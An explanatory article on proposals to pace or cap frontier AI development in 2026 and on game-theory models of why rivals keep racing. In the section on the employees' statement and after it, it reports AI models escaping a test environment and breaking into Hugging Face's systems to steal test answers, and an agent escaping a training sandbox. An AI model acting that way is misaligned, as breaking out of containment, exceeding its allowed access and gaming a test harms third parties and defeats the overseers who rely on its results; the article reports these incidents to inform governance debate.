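# Why competing states and firms fail to adopt agreed limits on AI development

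## Which limits on AI have been proposed, and which have been adopted?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Only a small number of companies do this work. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and the companies' own staff have proposed limits on frontier AI, from a six-month pause in training to a ban on building machines that far surpass people. Governments have adopted some rules for developers and banned some uses of AI. But as of early December 2026, no law, treaty or agreement between rival companies capped how capable a frontier model may become or how fast a company may improve it.

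### What a limit would apply to

A developer builds a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, engineers adjust a large neural network until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. The result is a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who obtained the file could run the model. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding it for useful answers and for finishing tasks. Staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its makers did not intend.

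A company's own researchers usually use a new model before customers do, partly to help build the next one. If AI systems did all the work of building the next model, with each generation designing and training its successor, the result would be full recursive self-improvement. Most of the 2026 proposals are about this prospect, which is no longer remote. In autumn 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

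A limit can apply at any of these stages, and the stage determines what it covers. A rule about public release, for example, does not cover a model that a company keeps in-house to speed up its research.

Proposals also differ in what they would restrict. The most drastic is a halt, in which developers stop training models beyond some level, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. A treaty could, for example, forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power but leave today's models in service. A milder proposal is pacing, in which developers keep building, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, for instance by waiting before they use a new model to develop the next one. Under a capability ceiling, developers may advance up to a set level, which rises once they can show that their safeguards are good enough for more capable models. A government can also ban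 particular uses without restricting development, as the European Union's AI Act does with social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

The boundaries between these kinds of limits are not sharp. For example, a ceiling that no developer can ever justify raising amounts to a halt. But the distinction between halting and pacing matters a lot in this debate, because several of the most prominent people calling for restraint reject a halt outright.

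Each kind of limit can be binding, with a legal or treaty obligation and a penalty for breaking it, or voluntary, with neither. A company may keep a voluntary pledge scrupulously, but its rivals know it can drop the pledge as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

Several terms from economics and political science recur in this subject. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or spends less on safety, because it fears a rival will get ahead. It is one form of collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each has reason not to do so alone. Sunk investment is money a company has already spent and cannot recover by stopping, such as the cost of a training run. Lock-in occurs when a technology becomes hard to leave because users, suppliers and institutions have adapted to it. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around an AI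 system is locked in to some degree, whatever its managers now think of it.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but the leading laboratories carried on training.

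Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he saw little that researchers could have learned from them about controlling stronger ones. This is a fair point about research on the models, but a pause might also have given people time to write rules and build the means of checking compliance, which the companies' own staff would complain in 2026 were missing.

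In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and for people around the world to decide democratically what limits AI should operate within. It said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. No one was named to judge when these conditions had been met. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning.

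### The employees' statement of July 2026

The next call came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Many senior staff signed, including Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

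The signatories worried about the automation of AI research. They saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they thought that industry, government and society might need to gain time. No one was slowing down, they explained, because competition strongly discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of development across the whole frontier. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described this collective action problem in a personal comment beneath the text: going slower would help, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

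The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause.

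Signing the statement committed nobody to anything. The signatories did not specify which tools they meant, what pace of development would be too fast, or who would decide when to use the tools. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the laboratories to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. The statement does show that senior people at fiercely competing firms wanted some way to slow down.

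That summer, OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The US government had already begun to intervene in particular releases. Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. These interventions did constrain developers, but officials applied them to one model at a time and, by Nolan's account, with few rules and little transparency, so rival developers had no common limit to plan around.

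### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly, he thought, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also now had an answer to his own question about the extra time. Current models are strong enough to show how alignment goes wrong, and he believed that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

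He said pacing meant that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders would confirm that they had. He said it did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order.

The first step is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, with access like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for others, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of this coordination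 are legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments where possible, paying attention to the problem of verifying compliance.

Anthropic voluntarily committed to the one step that concerns observation. The steps that would slow any developer down depend on other parties, and Amodei's outline of them does not specify a permitted rate of progress, a body to enforce it, or a date.

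The first step also drew criticism. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He seems right about penalties. An embedded evaluator can report a broken commitment, and the publicity may hurt the company, but the evaluator cannot fine it or stop a training run. Penalties, however, are of little use against violations that nobody can see, and Amodei presented the step as a way to make commitments verifiable. Embedded evaluators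 would be one part of a binding limit, if a government ever enacted one.

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed basing US legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, leaving the states free to go further in most areas. Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

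This time he also announced steps that slow Anthropic down. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next models in November, but it postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest, to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. And for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei described this waiting period as an experiment that might grow longer. Unlike most pledges in this field, all of these steps are specific enough for an outsider to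 check in principle, though Anthropic alone decides how long they last.

### Altman and Brockman's two principles

Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a capability ceiling in *People must remain in control of the future*. They based both the case for building AI and the case for limiting it on the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control. Their first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Their second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it goes beyond each successive capability threshold.

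Altman said on social media that the ceiling could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that OpenAI's post did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. The post did suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but until somebody sets that threshold, a timetable has nothing to refer to. Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, concluded that the post was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is accurate about its present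 effect, since no model that OpenAI might train tomorrow would break a rule in it. But it understates the importance of the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under most existing arrangements a company may proceed unless someone else shows a danger.

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. In his second essay, Amodei made a similar conditional promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Each company judges for itself whether its condition has been met.

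In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

### What was in force in early December 2026

None of these proposals had become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. The table lists the main measures that did apply. The binding ones regulate conduct, disclosure and use. The only listed measures that slow the development of a frontier model are voluntary steps by a single company.

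| Measure | What it does | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Gives outside assessors employee-like access to the company | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Postpones work on its next generation of models until at least January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Delays the use of a new frontier model in research on later ones | Voluntary |
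| Anthropic's release pause | Holds back general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commits leading US companies to internal safety measures and outside checks | Voluntary |
| US state laws, such as California's SB 53 | Require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Binding |
| European Union's AI Act | Bans listed uses, such as social scoring, and places safety duties on developers of the most capable models | Binding |
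| A cap on the capability or pace of frontier AI, shared by rival firms or states | None exists | Neither |

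## Why would an actor that wants restraint keep racing?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for restraint, yet both companies keep building stronger models. Some people who call for limits may be insincere, but a company or government that sincerely wants everyone to hold back can still have good reason to race, because its fortunes depend on its rivals' choices as well as its own. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the usual defence of racing, which is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

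Whether that defence is sound depends on how dangerous racing is. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the connection precise.

### One set of payoffs, four games

Suppose two sides each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 4. The numbers can stand for profit, security or anything else they value.

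The model can also include a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Its probability is zero if both sides hold back, q if one races, and p if both race. A side's expected payoff is its payoff without a disaster multiplied by the chance of avoiding one, so a lone racer expects 8(1 − q), a side that holds back alone expects 1 − q, and two racers expect 4(1 − p) each. Mutual restraint still gives each side 5.

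| q | p | Lone racer | Lone side holding back | Each, if both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 3.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | Assurance game |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Chicken |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Holding back is always best |

When racing is fairly safe (q = 0.1, p = 0.2), each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7.2 instead of 5 if its rival shows restraint, and 3.2 instead of 0.9 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 3.2, although both would have preferred the 5 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in it both sides could sign a statement in favour of restraint, sincerely mean it, and still race.

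If a single racer is already dangerous (q = 0.4, p = 0.5), racing against a restrained rival is no longer better than restraint, because it yields 4.8 instead of 5. But holding back alone is still worse than joining the race. Each side wants to match the other, which makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing would last once both sides expected it.

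In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. An AI race has the same payoff structure when one racer is fairly safe but two are very dangerous (q = 0.1, p = 0.8). Each side wants to be the only racer, but would rather give way than have both race. However, giving way is worth only slightly more than a joint race (0.9 against 0.8), so the danger of a joint race is a weak deterrent. A side does better to race if it sees even a 5% chance that its rival will give way.

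Finally, if the chance of disaster is 40% when one side races (q = 0.4) and 90% when both do (p = 0.9), each side should hold back whatever the other does. An actor that believed these figures and raced anyway would be making a mistake.

These cases differ only in their probabilities. An actor does best to hold back against a restrained rival when q exceeds 37.5%, but against a racing rival only when p exceeds (3 + q)/4, which is 77.5% when q is 10%. The second threshold is much higher because a racing rival already creates part of the danger, so holding back removes only the part that a second racer would add.

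Beliefs about risk therefore determine which problem the parties face and which remedy would work. In the prisoner's dilemma above, inspections alone would change nothing, since each side wants to race even if it is certain that the other will not. A penalty worth more than 2.3 to the racer would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side does. In the assurance game, no penalty is needed, but each side must be at least 87.5% sure that its rival will hold back. In chicken, the parties must settle who gives way, and a side can gain by visibly committing itself to racing. If holding back is always best, the only task is to convince people of the risk. Officials who argue about whether a treaty needs inspectors or sanctions may actually disagree about how dangerous AI is.

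Actors who think the danger is small may not want a limit at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated game in which two players who always develop unsafely earn 68 each, before accounting for any disaster, while two who always develop safely earn 59 each. On average, both players do worse by developing unsafely only if it carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything.

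In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer makes a similar calculation for recursive self-improvement. He assumes that starting the process gives a developer a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two such projects adds up, both players are better off when both go ahead at r = 1/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, and at r = 3/2 each is worse off by starting, whatever the other does. If a second project adds no danger, r = 3/2 produces an assurance game.

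Conitzer illustrates that last case with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one lit candle in either flat will burn down the whole house. Neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone. But if the neighbour's candles are already burning, going without doesn't make the house any safer. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this position, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. He suggests habit as the best explanation. The tenants have always burned tiny candles without harm, but the shop now sells only enormous ones. AI developers have likewise long expected one another to push ahead, and that expectation formed when the models were much less dangerous.

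### How competition erodes safety

Developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets nothing.

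If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When the maximum capability μ is large, skill counts for more relative to recklessness, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose first that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can stay ahead only if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ ≥ e. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the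 chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the winner's safety to 0.6.

Enmity can come from the size of the prize as much as from ill will. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended the model to include an agreement under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. If the winner must give away half, and the teams regard such donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the winner's safety in the example above rises from 0.3 to 0.48.

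Now suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level, s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. At this level, the gain from a slightly better chance of winning exactly offsets the extra danger if the team would have won anyway. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

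| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, and so, less obviously, does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability gambles on safety if that capability is low. When all capabilities are public, a close runner-up knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, so the leader has to cut as well.

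There are exceptions. When enmity is low, full openness can be safer than private knowledge, as the last row of the table shows. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

This result sometimes worries people who want outsiders to inspect AI companies, because inspections that only showed each company how close its rivals were could make matters worse. But an inspector can report whether a company has kept to a limit without publishing how good its models are. The model leaves out the choice at issue here, whether to hold back, since even a team that picks complete safety builds the AI if it wins. Its teams also can't disagree about how much danger a given precaution removes.

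### The case that states face a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) responds to calls for the United States to race China to superintelligence with a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. The paper accepts these assumptions and argues that they imply the United States should not race.

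If so, a state that is about to lose has reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. If the leading state got past that danger, it would still have to control a machine able to overpower the world's armies. An advantage that large would probably require a very rapid jump in capability, leaving little time to work out how to control the machine. If the state did control it, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power at home, so the race could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

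Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. This is a trust dilemma, a relative of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, and, if only one state races, 2 for that state and 0 for the one that holds back. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that even very imperfect compliance checks could be good enough.

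The inference follows from Katzke and Futerman's numbers, but it depends heavily on the payoff to a lone racer. They put that payoff at a fifth of the value of mutual restraint. In the assurance game worked out earlier, it was only slightly below the value of mutual restraint, so each side needed to be 87.5% sure of the other, even though mutual restraint was much better than a mutual race (5 against 2). Advocates of racing dispute the low payoff because they think a careful country that got there first would do very well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the military assumption by challenging the idea that winning brings a decisive advantage. If they are right, there is less reason to race, but also less reason to expect the loser to start a war.

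In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can become stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan (2025) replies in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this applies to the moment before a race begins. Once the race is under way, a developer compares going first with letting its rival go first. If both would deploy at the same level of safety, the expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of catastrophe can deter a first strike because the side that waits preserves the peace.

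The risk also cancels out in the worked example. If a second racer adds no danger (p = q), joining a race is better than staying out at any level of risk short of certainty. But this result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. An agreement is meant to change what the rival does, so the result explains why restraint is hard to start during a race, but it doesn't show that restraint must fail.

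### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed answer to the claim that self-interest forces states to race. It models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing state that wins has no chance of causing one.

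What each state should do depends on four further quantities. The capability gap measures how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, which is set to 1. Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's total victory. The last quantity is technological uncertainty, σ. A small gain in speed almost settles the race when σ is low, but improves a state's chance of winning much less when σ is high.

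The formulas in their appendix give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state should pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it should pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses: C at least | Pause even if the rival races: C at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
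| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, both states race when they judge the harm from an AI disaster to be less than 1.6 times the value of victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause if assured that the other would too. Above 8.9 times, each pauses without that assurance. A government that took human extinction seriously could easily put the harm above ten times the value of victory, so the conditions for a pause are not far-fetched.

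An uneven race can also lead to what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader should then pause whatever the other state does, because it is likely to win anyway and has little to gain from added risk. The laggard should race, since cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Any agreement therefore has to change the laggard's incentives.

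The "moratorium" in the model is closer to pacing than to a permanent halt. When both states pause, one of them still wins, but does so safely, and gains the winner's advantage. A permanent halt would deny that advantage to both. The evidence that governments are approaching the thresholds is weak. Roussel and colleagues cite the open letters of 2023 and 2025, polls showing public fear of extinction, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show rising concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still value a lead over its rival more than it fears losing control.

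### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Both of these arguments for restraint work best when the two states agree on how great the danger is. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs to future work, but their thresholds show what would happen if beliefs differed. For example, two evenly matched states might be in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, where one rates the harm at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried state's estimate is below the lower threshold, so it races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause if its rival did, but once it understands its rival's view, it races too. If it rated the harm at 10 instead, it would pause alone while its rival kept racing.

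Much the same happens in the worked example if side A believes that q is 0.4 and p is 0.5, while side B believes they are 0.1 and 0.2. These beliefs put A in an assurance game and B in a prisoner's dilemma. B races, and A, knowing this, races too because it expects 2.0 from racing and only 0.6 from restraint. Yet by its own estimates each side would prefer mutual restraint to this outcome, so both can truthfully say that they want a limit. Better inspections would not help, because they would only confirm A's fear about B. The parties need either a penalty large enough to restrain B or evidence that changes B's mind.

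In Katzke and Futerman's argument, disagreement about the risk of losing control raises the standard that an agreement has to meet. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement could change that decision by cutting the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. But if American officials thought the risk of losing control was only 1%, they would need to be more than 99% sure that China would not build it. The more confident a state is in its own engineers, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back. The argument therefore depends heavily on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states are well informed, and on well-informed states seeing a high risk of losing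 control.

Disagreement about risk is most awkward when each developer trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Tan adds this distrust to the model of a race already under way. The harm from a disaster then no longer cancels out of a developer's decision, because the developer believes that going first makes disaster less likely. Its extra incentive to go first equals the harm a disaster would do multiplied by the difference it sees between its own chance of building a safe system and its rival's. If each of two developers thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and the other's has an 80% chance, each believes that winning would cut the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. The incentive grows with the expected harm, so the people most frightened of AI may race hardest, even against each other, although they cannot both be the safer one. Tan sees this reasoning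 in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building frontier AI partly by the failings of the alternatives.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

None of these models shows which part of the incentive to race matters most. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the parts by modeling three competing AI companies. The model covers the period from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies divide their computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and customers. The model represents danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the hazard rate.

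Gan asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept the month. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, the answer would be 0.25 percentage points of hazard, added up over the whole period. A racing company demands about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the pressure to race | Size, in points per month of delay |
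|---|---|
| Discounting: profits are worth less if they come later | 0.25 |
| Harm to others: each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds | 0.50 |
| The contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the commercial prize | 7.5 |

Gan inferred the contest's seemingly overwhelming effect instead of measuring it. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, calculated that a month of delay at that pace would remove 8.3 points of hazard, and attributed to the contest the 7.5 points that the other two parts could not explain. Those 7.5 points would also include the effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as impatient investors or founders' vanity.

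The effect on the chance of catastrophe is less lopsided. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That starting figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. Removing the contest alone cuts it to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. But if each company first has to count all the harm its speed causes, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65%. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives more weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

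Like Armstrong and his co-authors, Gan finds that more competitors mean more pressure: the hazard a racing company demands per month of delay rises from 5.0 points with two companies to 10.6 with four. Their findings on openness seem to conflict because they consider different kinds. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if all of them publish every capability finding at once, because everyone can then catch up and nobody can win by hurrying. Armstrong and his co-authors consider news of a rival's progress, from which a company learns only how fast it must race.

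The model also assumes that all three companies agree about the hazard and keep to a fixed pace, whereas the two firms in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh choose how fast to advance over time. The answer again depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, and the harm that companies impose on others becomes the larger part. The case for making developers pay for the risks they create, rather than shrinking the prize, is therefore stronger when the estimated danger is lower.

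## Can rivals hold back without an enforcer?

AI companies compete with each other repeatedly, so one that abandons a limit has to face its rivals again, unlike a player in a game that ends after one choice. Each company can see what the others release and speed up in response. A company that holds back can therefore threaten to race if a rival does.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer gets 7.2, mutual restraint gives each side 5, and a mutual race gives each 3.2. Suppose two sides play it every year, and each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing forever after. A side that races first gains 2.2 that year but loses 1.8 in every later year, so it does worse overall if it values next year's payoff at more than 55% of this year's. The two sides need no court or inspector, because each has its own reasons to carry out the punishment.

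This simple repeated game ignores that progress in AI accumulates. A company that sprints for a year still has its lead the next year, and the danger depends on how capable the models have already become.

### Two firms that can change speed

Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built a model that includes both of these features. At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, its maximum. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds 1. (The model has no fixed unit of time, but years make it easier to follow.)

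The safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the same hazard rate λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even after a pause, models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

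Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. Its profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold, then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to close the gap while the leader waits, sometimes after advancing a little further.

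A strategy profile is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose that α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, and the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r + λ − x). If both firms pace forever, they face no hazard and their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.1, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 to each. If both race forever, their profits grow at 0.2, so racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ) to each.

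| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of permanent racing | Value of permanent pacing | Equilibrium profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | Both (lower cut-off) |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Both |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | 5 | Both (upper cut-off) |
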